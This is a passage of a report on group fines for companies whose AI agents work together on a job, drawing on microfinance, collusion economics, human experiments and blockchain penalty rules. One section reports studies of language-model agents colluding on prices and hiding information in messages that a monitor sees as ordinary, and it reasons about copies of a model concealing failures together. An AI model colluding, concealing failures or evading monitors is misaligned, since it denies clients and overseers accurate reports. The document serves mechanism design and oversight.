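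The Philippine result is more encouraging for operators who do not know each other, because it suggests that liability matters most where ties are weak. But even the least-known of those borrowers met the rest of her centre every week. Strong ties can also unite a group against whoever enforces the penalty.

Group liability may also put off the most reliable members, who expect to pay for others more often than others pay for them. New borrowers in the converted Philippine centres were less likely to report trouble repaying than new borrowers in centres that kept group liability. This suggests that some good borrowers had been staying away, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. A platform with group fines could similarly lose its most careful operators.

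### Free-riding on checking

Stiglitz gives two reasons why checking weakens in large groups. Each member would prefer someone else to do the work and face the resentment that comes from reporting a neighbour. Each member also loses so little from any one default that checking is hardly worthwhile.

Suppose one of the four operators has made a careless mistake that will go through unless another operator checks the work. One check costs 1 and is enough to catch the mistake. At a fine of 80, catching it saves each of the other three operators 4. Each of them therefore gains 3 by checking if it expects nobody else to check, but saves 1 by not checking if it expects somebody else to.

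If the operators decide separately and all behave in the same way, they cannot all be certain to check, because each would then prefer to skip it. They cannot all be certain to skip it either. In equilibrium, each checks with a probability *p* at which checking and skipping cost it the same. With *k* possible checkers, the chance that the other *k* − 1 all skip it is (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1), so

4(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) = 1.

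The chance that all *k* of them skip it is therefore

(1 − *p*)^*k* = 0.25^(*k*/(*k*−1)).

| Possible checkers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

A mistake is therefore more likely to get through when more operators could have caught it. Some checking is also wasted, because two or three operators may check the same work. Each operator loses 1 on average, either by paying for a check or by risking the fine. The three therefore lose 3 in total, when a single check would have cost 1.

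Higher fines make checking more likely. With a fine of 200 per operator, preventing the mistake saves each of the others 10, and the chance that nobody checks falls to about 3% with three possible checkers and 8% with ten. Splitting the harm equally makes checking less likely. If eleven operators share a harm of 200, each pays about 18, so preventing the mistake saves each of them only 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. That is less than the cost of a check, so nobody checks, which is Stiglitz's second reason.

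A cheaper solution is to decide in advance who checks. If everyone knows the pharmacy is responsible for checking prescriptions, the other operators will leave it to the pharmacy. The pharmacy then gains 3 by checking, so it will check without an extra penalty. Recording each check on the work itself has a similar effect. The last operator able to check can see whether anyone has already done so, and will check if nobody has. That operator ends up doing all the checking, so it could reasonably charge the others for it.

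The calculation assumes that every operator can check and that a single check always works. In a real chain, an operator can usually check only the work that reaches it. The prescribing company, for example, never sees which medicine the pharmacy hands to the drone. After the drone, only the patient is left to check the delivery.

### When members can check one another

To check one another, members first need to see each other's work. Farmers in the same village can see what a neighbour has planted, but the operator of an AI agent sees only the work it receives. The operator may not notice that a supplier has switched to a cheaper model until the results get worse.

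Members also need a way to act on what they see. In the Philippine centres with group liability, members sometimes forced out women who did not pay. Once the bank removed the liability, members did this less and loan officers did it more. An operator can refuse a bad handoff, but it usually cannot remove the company that sent it. Refusing may also delay the job and cost the operator its own payment, so it may be tempted to accept doubtful work.

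Checking is easier when members have chosen each other. Ghatak (1999) and others who study group lending argue that borrowers use what they know about their neighbours to pick good partners. In the earlier example, a farmer pays the 50 only when her own project succeeds. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one therefore saves a safe farmer 0.9 × 0.3 × 50 = 13.5, but a risky farmer only 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 = 9. Safe farmers gain more from a safe partner, so they tend to group together, which leaves risky farmers to group with each other.

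This sorting is weaker among operators that have deposited their fines in advance. A careful partner saves an operator 4 per job whether or not that operator is careful, so careful operators have no special reason to seek each other out. When a coordinating agent picks the group, operators don't choose their partners.

Free choice can also have unexpected effects. Existing members knew newcomers better in the Philippine centres that dropped group liability than in those that kept it. Giné and Karlan think group liability had made women reluctant to invite friends and relatives they might have to punish.

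Finally, members need to expect to deal with one another again. Grameen's borrowers wanted their next loan and went on living beside the people they had let down. An operator that saves 4 by being careless loses nothing when its partners refuse to work with it again if it would never have met them again or can return under a new name. Agents brought together for a single job therefore do not satisfy this condition. They also cannot choose or expel partners, and they see only part of each other's work. Their operators may be better placed, since two companies can deal with each other for years even if no two of their agents meet twice.

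## Preventing collusion, concealment and sabotage

Companies that deal with each other for years can also cover for one another more easily, and a fine of 80 on each of the four operators gives them a shared reason to do so. If one of them notices a failure that the client has missed, the group saves 320 by not reporting it.

Many failures are easy to notice. A patient who receives the wrong medicine, for example, may notice the mistake from the label. Concealment is a greater danger when the harm is slow or looks like bad luck, as when a patient's dose is slightly too high for months.

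### Whether a group enforces the rule or resists it

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modelled this choice in work published in 1988 and 1990. In his model, an authority punishes a whole group when any member breaks a rule. Members can do nothing, resist the authority together, or press one another to comply, and each can be rational. Compliance lasts only if members prefer it to both alternatives. The best response depends on the group's size and cohesion, among other factors.

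If all four operators are careful and report every failure, each can expect to pay 4 + 0.02 × 80 = 5.6 per job. If they instead agree to skip care and hide their failures, and a hidden failure is discovered with probability *d*, each can expect to pay 0.22 × 80 × *d* = 17.6*d*. Colluding therefore costs them less when *d* is below about 32%.

Raising the fine from 80 to 200 per operator makes careless resistance profitable only when *d* is below about 18%. But the group then saves 800 rather than 320 by staying silent about a failure, so its members will spend more to hide one. If falsifying the logs cost 500, for example, it would be worthwhile only at the higher fine.

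Cohesion within a group can reduce carelessness or help conceal it, because members who can punish a careless partner can also punish one who informs the platform. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports simulations in which incentives to work for the common good led groups to enforce norms against such work.

A group can enforce a rule that each of its members would prefer to break. *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989) found that the willingness to make others cooperate was surprisingly robust compared with the willingness to cooperate oneself. Suppose the fine on each operator is only 60. An operator's own care then saves it 3 and costs it 4, so it skips care. A partner's care also saves it 3 but costs it nothing, so it will press that partner to be careful if the pressure costs less than 3. If all four operators do this, all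 four may end up careful. Heckathorn thought that such hypocrisy might be crucial while cooperation is getting started.

### When cooperation among members helps the designer

Economists call a private agreement between members a side contract. It might commit them to act in certain ways or to share their bonuses and fines. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a review from the Toulouse School of Economics, finds that the effect of side contracts depends mainly on whether members can see each other's effort.

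Suppose two agents work on separate projects. Each project succeeds 80% of the time if its agent works hard and 40% of the time otherwise. Working hard costs the agent 4. An agent paid only for its own success needs a bonus of 10 to work hard, because working hard raises its chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points. The employer then pays 16 on average for the two projects.

If the agents can see each other's effort and make binding agreements about it, the employer can offer them a joint bonus of 16.67, payable only if both projects succeed. If both work hard, their expected bonus is 0.64 × 16.67 = 10.67, which leaves 2.67 after the cost of effort. If neither works hard, their expected bonus is also 2.67 (0.16 × 16.67). A slightly larger bonus therefore makes hard work the better choice, and the employer gets the same effort for about a third less money.

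The same bonus fails if the agents decide separately. Each would receive half of it, and one agent's effort would raise its own expected pay by only 0.8 × 0.4 × 8.33 = 2.67, which is less than 4. The fine of 50 on each operator also works only if the operators coordinate.

Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that side contracts between agents never help the employer when the agents cannot see each other's effort. In that case, the agents know nothing about each other's work that the employer doesn't know, so the employer could have written any useful payments between them into their original contracts. Their private deals can therefore only limit what the employer can achieve.

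Competition between members is especially easy to undermine. Suppose each of two agents earns a bonus only when it succeeds and the other fails. They can agree that the winner will give the bonus to the loser, and then neither has a reason to work hard. A platform that tried to prevent collusion by rewarding the best operator in each chain could run into this problem.

These results assume that the employer can see whether each project succeeded, so the agents can coordinate their effort and share their pay but cannot hide the outcome. Under a group penalty for AI failures, the members may hold the only evidence that anything went wrong, so even members who cooperate well on the work may also cooperate to suppress that evidence.

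### Paying a member to report

Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, studied what happens when an employer relies on one worker's report about another. An architect draws up a plan and a builder carries it out. The builder can tell from the plan whether the architect worked hard, but nobody can observe the builder's effort. Everyone can see whether the project succeeds.

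In the simplest scheme, the employer pays the architect for a successful project only if the builder reports that the plan was good. With the same costs and probabilities as before, this would reduce the employer's average wage bill from 16 to 12. But a lazy architect can offer the builder a share of the wage for a false report, and the builder loses nothing by accepting, because his own pay does not depend on his report.

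Bribery is harder if the workers have no money of their own, because they can then pay a bribe only from the wages they earn after a success. A builder who promises part of those wages to the architect has less reason to work hard, which makes success less likely. Companies that run AI agents usually have other funds, so a designer should not count on this protection.

Baliga and Sjöström's main remedy is to stop asking for reports and make one worker responsible for the other. In many cases the employer should hire a single general contractor, who receives all the money and pays the other worker. The builder suits this role when the architect's effort is relatively cheap to obtain, because the builder can inspect the plan before paying for it. In the pharmacy chain, the pharmacy could take responsibility for the prescription and choose the prescribing company. The client would then have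 one company to hold liable, although that company would need enough money to pay for the others' failures.

They also consider keeping reports secret, which makes paying for silence risky because the architect cannot verify what the builder reported. But a group fine may itself reveal the report. If only the pharmacy knew about a failure and everyone was then fined, the others would know that the pharmacy had reported it. Secrecy helps only if the platform could plausibly have found the failure in some other way. It also fails if the employer is willing to collude, since the employer can persuade one worker to send whichever message reduces the other's wages. A platform that keeps the fines could likewise encourage false reports.

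### Why a large reward invites sabotage

Now suppose only one of the four operators has evidence of a failure, and reporting it would make each of them pay a fine of 80. The other three can offer that operator up to 240 to stay silent, so a reward for reporting must exceed 80 + 240 = 320. If the platform exempts the reporter from the fine, the reward must still exceed 240.

The platform would struggle to fund such a reward. It would collect 240 from the other three operators and pay all of it to the reporter, leaving nothing for the client's loss of 200.

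A reward of this size also makes it profitable to cause a failure. An operator could sabotage a job, keep the evidence and collect 240 for reporting it. Suppose investigators identify a saboteur with probability *s*, and the platform then withholds the reward and takes the operator's deposit of 100. Sabotage pays if

240(1 − *s*) > 100*s*,

which is true whenever *s* is below about 71%. The best tracing methods identify the right agent about 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but those tests used accidental failures. A saboteur would plant evidence against somebody else.

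Even operators that would never sabotage a job would have less reason to be careful. If each of the four is equally likely to have the evidence, each has a three-in-four chance of paying 80 after a failure and a one-in-four chance of receiving 240, so failures cost them nothing on average. A higher fine does not help. If the fine is *F*, the three without the evidence can offer a bribe of up to 3*F*, and a reward that matches it again cancels the expected fine.

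An operator might also accept the fine to hurt its competitors. If it causes a failure, it pays 80 and the other three lose a combined 240. Blockchain designers call the ratio of the competitors' loss to the operator's own, here 3, the griefing factor.

### Cheaper ways to bring failures to light

Giving more operators the evidence reduces the reward needed to prevent concealment. Suppose the platform exempts and rewards the first operator to report, and each operator with evidence remains free to report even after others have agreed to keep quiet. Concealment then requires paying every operator with evidence at least as much as the reward, and only the operators without evidence have a reason to pay.

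| Operators with evidence | Most that the others would pay in total | Reward needed to break the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | More than 240 |
| 2 | 160 | More than 80 |
| 3 | 80 | More than about 27 |
| 4 | 0 | Any reward |

The neutral relay suggested earlier for tracing lost messages could also give several operators a copy of the evidence. This would not help if the operators could keep one another silent, for example by threatening to stop doing business with anyone who talked. They would then act as one group, and the reward would have to exceed 240 again.

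Independent detection works however well the operators keep their agreements. A platform can audit a random sample of finished jobs, ask clients to check results, or insert work with known faults and see whether anyone reports it. If a hidden failure comes to light with probability *d* and all four then pay 80, silence costs the group 320*d* on average. With a single exempt witness, the reward then needs to exceed only 240 − 320*d*. The table also shows how often investigators would have to catch a saboteur to make sabotage unprofitable.

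| Chance that a hidden failure comes to light | Reward needed for one witness | Share of saboteurs that investigators must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 71% |
| 25% | 160 | 62% |
| 50% | 80 | 44% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

Better detection therefore helps with both problems, because a smaller reward is then enough to obtain reports and gives less reason for sabotage. Reducing the reward without improving detection also reduces sabotage, but a single witness will then take the bribe.

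Exemption without a reward is safer, and at a detection rate above 75% it is enough to persuade even a sole witness to report. At lower detection rates it can still work if all four operators have the evidence and none trusts the others to stay silent. Competition authorities rely on the same distrust when they offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

Full exemption weakens the incentive for care. If each operator is equally likely to report first, it pays the fine after only three failures in four. To compensate, the fine would have to rise from 80 to about 107, which is more than an operator with a deposit of 100 can pay.

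A discount for the first operator to report avoids this. If that operator pays 20 and the other three pay 100, the average is still 80, and no operator pays more than its deposit. If all four have the evidence and the platform fines everyone 100 for a failure it finds itself, an operator that keeps quiet can expect to pay 100*d*. Reporting first is cheaper as long as *d* is above 20%. The discount works only if no operator can count on being first. An operator that always reported first would pay 20 per failure, so care would save it only 1 per job.

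Rotating the members makes long-running agreements harder to sustain. As Fleckinger and colleagues point out, repeated dealings can hold a group together even when its members cannot pay one another. Suppose the four operators skip care and hide every failure, with no risk of discovery. Each saves 5.6 per job compared with being careful and reporting. An exempt reporter receives a reward of 80 but gives up this saving on every later job. If it expects at least 15 more jobs with the same partners, it will keep quiet even without a bribe. If the platform changes the group every ten jobs, the reporter gains more by reporting.

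Rotation also removes the long relationships that help members check one another. A compromise would be to keep companies that exchange work in the same group and rotate an outside inspector, who has no fine to avoid and no long-standing relationship to protect. Inspectors add a cost and can also take bribes, but the companies would have to make a new deal with each one.

### Experiments on collective sanctions in people

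The earliest laboratory test seems to be an unpublished 2007 study by the political scientist Eric Dickson, summarised in *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021). Players in groups of five chose how much to invest in a shared project, and one of the five acted as an authority that could punish the others collectively. The threat of punishment raised cooperation slightly and briefly when the authority earned more from higher investment, but lowered it when the authority's interests were opposed to the group's. This is another reason to keep fines away from a platform that profits from them.

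Chapkovski's own experiment replaced the authority with a computer. At Columbia University, 108 participants played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to invest. Every token invested paid half a token to each of the three members, so investing was good for the group but cost the investor half a token. The computer checked each group with a probability of one in three. If it found that someone had invested 10 tokens or fewer, it took 7 tokens either from that player or from all three. In half the treatments, players could also pay to punish one another after each round.

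| Who paid the computer's fine | Could players punish each other? | Average investment, out of 20 | Share of choices below the required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the offender | No | 8.20 | 47% |
| All three | No | 8.06 | 51% |
| Only the offender | Yes | 11.35 | 31% |
| All three | Yes | 10.03 | 36% |

Collective fines made no clear difference when players could not punish each other. When players could, investment was lower under collective fines, although supporters of such fines would expect them to work best in this case. Most participants considered the collective rule unfair, which may have discouraged those who had complied.

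The evidence is weaker than it looks. The fine cost an offender about 2.3 tokens per round on average, while investing the required 11 tokens cost 5.5, so neither rule made compliance worthwhile for a selfish player. The difference between the two treatments with peer punishment is based on 19 groups. Chapkovski reports a significance level of about 1%, but the test appears to treat each player's 15 choices as independent. A regression that allows for repeated choices by the same person shows no clear overall effect of collective fines.

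Larger and more recent experiments are more favourable to group punishment. Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues (*The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, 2026) had 702 people in Britain play a tax-reporting game for five rounds. In some treatments there was a 30% chance of an audit, and a player caught cheating was fined either alone or along with the other two members of the group. The risk of punishment raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points, and group punishment raised it by 5.6 points more than individual punishment. Perhaps some players did not want others to suffer for what they had done, which would be a less reliable motive among companies.

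*When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (Schild) describes four experiments that come closer to an unattributable fault. Participants privately wrote down a number, saw a random number on a screen, and earned money if they said the two matched. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but the researchers knew how many matches to expect by chance, so they could estimate the total amount of lying. The threat of collective punishment reduced lying by roughly 40%.

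The threat may have worked by showing people what others expected of them. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues used a similar game with 1,556 participants. One group faced a collective penalty if lying exceeded a threshold, but the penalty was smaller than what each person could gain by lying. A second group faced no penalty and was told only that lying should stay below the same threshold. Both groups lied less than a group with no threshold, and the second group lied least. The penalty apparently led some people to think about what they could lose by lying instead of whether it was acceptable. A clear standard for each operator's work may therefore achieve part of what a fine is meant to do, at least where people make the decisions.

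Consent may also matter. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), players saw their group's exact total contribution but received only unreliable signals about each member's contribution. Some groups could commit beforehand to collective punishment if cooperation fell short of a target. These groups cooperated more than groups with no punishment or with punishment aimed at individuals. Duell and colleagues attribute this to combining commitment with a penalty that applied to everyone. The result adds a practical reason to the moral one for letting operators agree to the terms before a job starts.

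In all of these experiments, the players had no way to interfere with the checks, such as by bribing a witness or altering a record. According to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group*, players in the tax game could not communicate at all. The results therefore provide considerable evidence on whether a group penalty discourages individual misconduct, but almost none on whether a group would conceal a failure.

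### Coordination among AI agents

Studies of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 examined collusion more directly. In simulated markets, some agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, much like the pricing agents that Reid and colleagues describe. In other experiments, models hid information in messages that looked ordinary to a monitor, often after researchers had prompted or trained them to do so. The results varied with the model and the wording of its instructions, so they show that such coordination is possible, but not how common it would be in commercial use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also exchanged messages, although they were meant to work in isolation.

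The operator pays a group fine, so an agent has no automatic reason to avoid it. An agent might still hide a failure if its operator had told it to keep costs down, or if its training had rewarded it for appearing successful, so a cover-up could happen without any operator ordering it.

Copies of the same model may collude without exchanging messages. If they have similar instructions and face similar situations, they will tend to make the same choice. A copy may also be able to predict what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place. Unlike human conspirators, copies may not have to find out first whether they can trust one another.

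Giving all four operators the evidence might fail as a remedy if their agents are copies that expect to act alike. With independent decision-makers, any reward was enough, because each could gain by reporting while the others stayed silent. Four copies that expect to act alike compare only two outcomes. If all stay silent, no operator pays. If all report at once, each operator has a one-in-four chance of being first and receiving the reward, and a three-in-four chance of paying 80. Reporting is better only if the reward exceeds 240, the same amount as when a single witness could be bribed.

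Similar choices are a problem even when the agents aren't reasoning about the fine. Suppose a model fails to report a serious fault in 30% of cases. If four agents with this failure rate decide independently, all of them stay silent less than 1% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all of them stay silent 30% of the time. Real copies would fall in between, because their instructions differ and their outputs are partly random. A designer can measure this before deployment by giving the copies the same hidden fault many times and counting how often none of them reports it. If that happens often, at least one of the agents with access to the evidence should run on another developer's model, or ordinary software should send the error reports automatically.

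## How blockchains penalise faults with no provable culprit

Blockchains collect penalties automatically, without a court or an investigator. Their designers therefore have to decide in advance what evidence is enough to justify taking someone's money, including when it does not show who was at fault.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. On a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, the operators of these computers are called validators. Each validator deposits money, called its stake, and votes on which blocks of transactions belong in the record, with each vote weighted by stake. At regular intervals the validators vote on a checkpoint. When two successive checkpoints have each received votes from validators holding two-thirds of the stake, the earlier one becomes final. Software that follows the rules will never remove a final block.

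Some faults have a provable culprit. Every vote carries a digital signature, so a validator's signatures on two conflicting blocks prove that it signed both. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (Buterin, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2019) explains why this evidence always implicates a large group if two conflicting checkpoints both become final. Each checkpoint needs votes from two-thirds of the stake, so validators with at least a third of the stake must have signed both.

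A validator's missing vote does not show who was at fault. The validator's computer may have been switched off, the network may have delayed the vote, or other validators may have received it and left it out, and the record looks the same in each case. The pharmacy and the prescribing company faced this problem when one log recorded an allergy warning as sent and the other had no trace of it.

### Proofs about who caused a stall

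When enough votes are missing, the chain stops finalising blocks, which computer scientists call a liveness failure. A safety failure occurs when the chain finalises two conflicting records.

*Babylon* (Tas, Yu and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can reliably assign blame for a liveness failure from the blockchain alone. Suppose a group of attackers stops communicating with the honest validators and privately builds its own version of the chain. The attackers appear absent from the public version, and the honest validators appear absent from the private one because they never saw the blocks they were supposed to vote on. When the attackers later publish their version, validators that were online throughout know what happened, but a newcomer can't tell from the two versions which group was at fault. Any rule that fines absent validators will fine honest ones if it is applied to the attackers'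 version.

Tas and colleagues proved that no proof-of-stake protocol can both stay safe and guarantee to identify even one culprit after a stall, unless it relies on something trusted outside the blockchain. This holds even if messages between honest validators always arrive promptly.

One remedy for a stalled chain is an outside record, kept on a separate chain that Bitcoin's miners maintain. When someone reports a stall, validators must post their next votes there, and any validator whose vote does not appear within a set number of blocks loses its stake. The waiting period protects honest validators whose votes arrive late. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) shows that if the outside service stores only summaries of the blocks, attackers who control more than half of the validators can still stall the chain without anyone being able to prove it.

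Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accountable Liveness* that blame can be assigned without outside help if and only if attackers control fewer than half of the validators and the network is unreliable less than half of the time. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which put no limit on the number of attackers.

In one method, validators that see no progress during a period publish lists of the validators they blame. If messages arrive on time and the period's lead validator is honest, honest validators blame only attackers, and a majority blames at least a third of all validators. If the network is failing, the lists may be wrong.

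Suppose 5 of 12 validators are attackers and the network works in just over half of all periods. A rule that convicts any validator blamed by a majority in more than half of all periods will never convict an honest one, because a majority can blame an honest validator only when the network is failing. But the rule may not convict any attackers either. At least four attackers are blamed in each working period, so the five can take turns escaping blame. Each is then blamed in only about 41% of periods.

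Lewis-Pye and colleagues therefore discard the least reliable periods first. With 12 validators, they keep a period only if a majority blamed at least four validators and at least two of those names recur in half or more of the periods. Every working period passes this test. A failing period can pass only if it shares two names with a working one, and those two must be attackers. The remaining periods average more than three blamed attackers each. With five attackers, at least one must therefore be blamed in more than half of these periods, which is now enough for a conviction under the rule.

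The full method can convict many more. For *n* validators, a design limit of *m* attackers and a network that fails a fraction *x* of the time, the number it identifies can come arbitrarily close to

*m* − ⌊(1 + *x*)(*m* − *n*/3) / (1 − *x*)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 90 validators and a limit of 40 attackers, this is 28 if the network fails 10% of the time and 22 if it fails 30% of the time. As the survey *SoK* (2026) points out, the proof counts validators and not their stake, so the results carry over to stake only if all validators have equal amounts.

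### Silence towards only some of the others

An attacker can also send its votes to most validators and withhold them from a few. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2026) proved that such attacks are impossible to trace below a certain size.

If at most eight of a network's 31 validators are dishonest, complaints from eight validators that they never received validator A's votes do not prove that A is at fault. A may be dishonest and have withheld its votes from all eight, or A may be honest and the eight may be lying. Everyone else would receive exactly the same messages in both cases, so further communication could not settle the question. If nine complain, at least one must be honest, so A is at fault, provided that the network did not lose the messages.

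This is the proof promised earlier for faults where no evidence can tell the suspects apart. It also explains why the allergy warning is so difficult. Only two companies are involved, so if one accuses the other and the other denies it, either could be lying.

Nine complaints are too few in real networks because some messages get lost. Cheng and colleagues tested what would happen if 2% of messages went missing. Under a rule that penalised a validator once complaints against it outnumbered the possible attackers, 91.2% of honest validators were wrongly accused. Requiring complaints from a majority reduced that figure to 0.002%, but it also lets some attackers escape punishment. In one of their configurations with 31 validators, an attacker can ignore up to ten honest validators without being punished.

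The proof assumes that each validator sees only the messages it sends and receives. The limit would not apply to a trusted monitor that saw every message, or to the neutral relay recommended earlier for handoffs between companies.

### Ethereum's inactivity leak

Ethereum can penalise validators that don't vote without proof that they are at fault. Each validator should vote once per epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. If four epochs (about 26 minutes) pass without a new final checkpoint, a rule called the inactivity leak begins to reduce the stake of validators whose votes are missing.

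Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, set out the calculation. Each validator has an inactivity score. During a leak, the score rises by 4 in every epoch in which the validator fails to vote correctly and falls by 1 in every epoch in which it does, but never below zero. The loss in each epoch is

score × stake / 2²⁶.

A validator that never votes has a score of about 4*t* after *t* epochs, so its losses accelerate. If it began with 32 ETH, the usual stake, it has about 32 × e^(−*t*²/2²⁵) ETH left. The table applies this formula and the corresponding one for a validator that votes in every other epoch.

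| Length of the leak | ETH lost by a validator that never votes | ETH lost by a validator that votes every other epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 week | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 weeks | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| About 3 weeks | 15.3, followed by removal | 7.0 |

Validators therefore lose very little in a short outage. The leak is meant to shrink the absent validators' share of the vote until the active ones hold two-thirds and can finalise blocks again. The leak then ends and the scores fall quickly. Ethereum had its first leak in May 2023.

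Only validators whose votes are missing lose stake, so the loss is not a group penalty. They are penalised without proof of fault, since some may have voted and had their votes censored.

Under the second part of the rule, no validator earns anything for voting during a leak, even by voting correctly every time. These rewards are withheld without anyone having to find out who caused the stall, so this is a group penalty in the sense used throughout this report, though a mild one. It also stops validators from earning their usual voting rewards while they keep other validators' votes out of the record.

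### Attacks that exploit the leak

The leak can break the blockchain if the network splits. Suppose a broken connection cuts half of the validators off from the other half. Each half sees the other as absent and continues on its own version of the chain. After about three weeks, both versions remove the absent validators and finalise, which leaves two conflicting final records even though nobody has broken a rule.

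Buterin and colleagues had found the same three-week minimum for an earlier version of the protocol. They accepted this risk in exchange for a guarantee that the validators still online, however few, could eventually finalise again. Three weeks should be long enough for people to notice and repair a broken network.

Attackers who can reach both regions can make the process much faster. Pavloff and colleagues considered two strategies. In the first, the attackers vote on both versions in every epoch. This is provable misconduct, but they lose stake for it only after the regions reconnect, which is too late to prevent the damage. In the second, they alternate between the versions from one epoch to the next. They never sign conflicting votes, and they lose stake more slowly than a validator that is always absent. Once the honest voters and the attackers together hold two-thirds of the stake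 on each version, the attackers vote twice in a row on one and then twice in a row on the other, which finalises both.

| Attackers' share of the stake | Days until both versions finalise, voting on both at once | Days until both versions finalise, alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 10% | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| 20% | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 33% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Slashing does little to discourage this attack, because alternating takes only slightly longer and avoids the slashing penalty. The attackers can also delay finality on purpose. While the leak lasts, honest validators on the other version lose stake faster than the attackers do, and the attackers' share can rise above one-third, the level at which the protocol stops being safe.

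Pavloff and colleagues consider these attacks unlikely in practice because most of them require a split lasting days or weeks. They also describe one that needs no split, in which the attackers repeatedly lead honest validators to switch between two versions of the chain. This attack has some chance of pushing the attackers' share above one-third, but only if they start close to that level. Even failed attacks can make honest validators lose stake.

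### Penalties that grow with the number of offenders

A validator that signs conflicting votes is slashed. On Ethereum, the penalty has several parts, including losing some of its stake and being removed from the validator set.

A slashed validator pays an initial penalty immediately. For a validator with 32 ETH, this used to be 1 ETH. The Electra upgrade of May 2025 reduced it to about 0.0078 ETH, or 1/4,096 of the stake, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. Electra also allowed one validator to hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32, a validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake, but at the new rate it loses 0.5 ETH.

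The validator then waits about 36 days to withdraw its money. It cannot vote during this time but still pays a penalty for each missed vote. Kiln's *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum* put the total of these penalties at about 0.072 ETH when there were 660,000 validators, or roughly nine times the new initial penalty.

The largest part depends on how many others were slashed at about the same time. eth2book.info's *Part 2* calls it the correlation penalty and places it halfway through the wait, 18 days after the slashing. Let *S* be the total stake slashed during the 18 days on either side of the offence, and *T* the total stake of all active validators. The validator loses

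stake × 3*S*/*T*,

up to its entire stake. If 0.1% of all stake is slashed in this period, a validator with 32 ETH loses about 0.1 ETH. At 1% it loses about 1 ETH, and at one-third or more it loses everything. Before Electra, the calculation rounded down to whole ETH, so a validator of this size paid nothing unless slightly more than 1% of all stake was slashed. No wave of slashing had come close to that by the time of the upgrade.

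The designers could not observe intent, so they used the number of offenders as a substitute. A single double vote is probably an accident and does little harm, while validators holding a third of the stake voting twice is what an attack on finality would look like. The substitute is imperfect because a bug in widely used software could make thousands of careful validators sign conflicting votes in the same hour, and they would lose as much money as attackers. But the penalty also gives validators a reason to avoid the software and hosting companies that everyone else uses.

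Only validators with two conflicting signatures pay the correlation penalty, so it is not a group penalty. But the amount each offender pays depends on what other validators did, which makes it partly a form of shared liability among offenders.

Tezos, another proof-of-stake blockchain, has a similar rule called adaptive slashing. *Canonical LST* (Bourgoin, Breitman et al., 2026) describes a penalty for double votes that rises with the fraction of validators voting twice at the same block height. Tezos counts only offences at one height, whereas Ethereum counts all offences within about five weeks, so two unrelated accidents a week apart would raise each other's penalties on Ethereum but not on Tezos. A Tezos validator that proposes two conflicting blocks pays according to a fixed schedule, however many others do the same.

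Polkadot originally applied the same idea to absence. If *k* of its *n* validators were offline, each of them lost a fraction of its stake equal to

0.07 × min(1, 3(*k* − *n*/10 − 1)/*n*),

and nothing if this was negative. With 300 validators, 30 could be offline without any penalty. If 60 were offline, each lost about 2%, and the loss reached its maximum of 7% at 131. An isolated failure was free because the network could easily cope with it. As on Ethereum, validators that stayed online kept their stake.

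Bourgoin and colleagues also describe a pool in which innocent people do pay. Anyone can deposit money in the pool, and the Tezos protocol distributes it among many validators. If the protocol slashes one of them, every share in the pool loses value. With 1,000,000 tez in the pool, a penalty of 10,000 tez costs each depositor 1% of their holding, including those who have asked to leave but are still waiting for their money. The pool therefore works like mutual insurance, and depositors cannot choose which validators they insure. The protocol can identify the validator at fault and removes it.

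### The griefing factor

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, measures how cheaply an attacker can hurt others with the griefing factor, which is the victims' losses divided by the attacker's own. For the four operators, it was 3. If all *n* members of a group pay the same fine, a saboteur pays one fine and costs the others *n* − 1, so the factor would be 9 in a group of ten.

Tracing lowers the factor. If investigators identify the right operator with probability *q* and fine only that operator, the saboteur pays with probability *q* and an innocent operator pays with probability 1 − *q*. The factor is (1 − *q*)/*q*, whatever the size of the fine. At *q* = 0.7 it is about 0.43, and at *q* = 0.25, which is no better than guessing, it is 3 again. These figures assume the saboteur does not plant evidence against somebody else.

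The inactivity leak's griefing factor can be very low or very high, depending on who attacks. Suppose validators normally earn 3% a year from voting. If a third of them stop voting for a week, they lose about 7% of their stake. The other two-thirds lose a week's rewards, about 0.06% of their stake. The griefing factor is less than 0.02, which means the attackers lose in total more than 50 times as much as the other validators.

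Suppose that validators with 51% of the stake keep voting but leave everyone else's votes out of the record. The chain cannot finalise, so the leak begins, and the other 49% appear to be absent. After about three weeks, the victims have lost nearly half of their stake, while the attackers have lost only three weeks of rewards. The griefing factor is now more than 250. Users could respond by abandoning the attackers' version of the chain, but people outside the protocol would have to decide who had really been absent, which is the problem Tas and colleagues identified.

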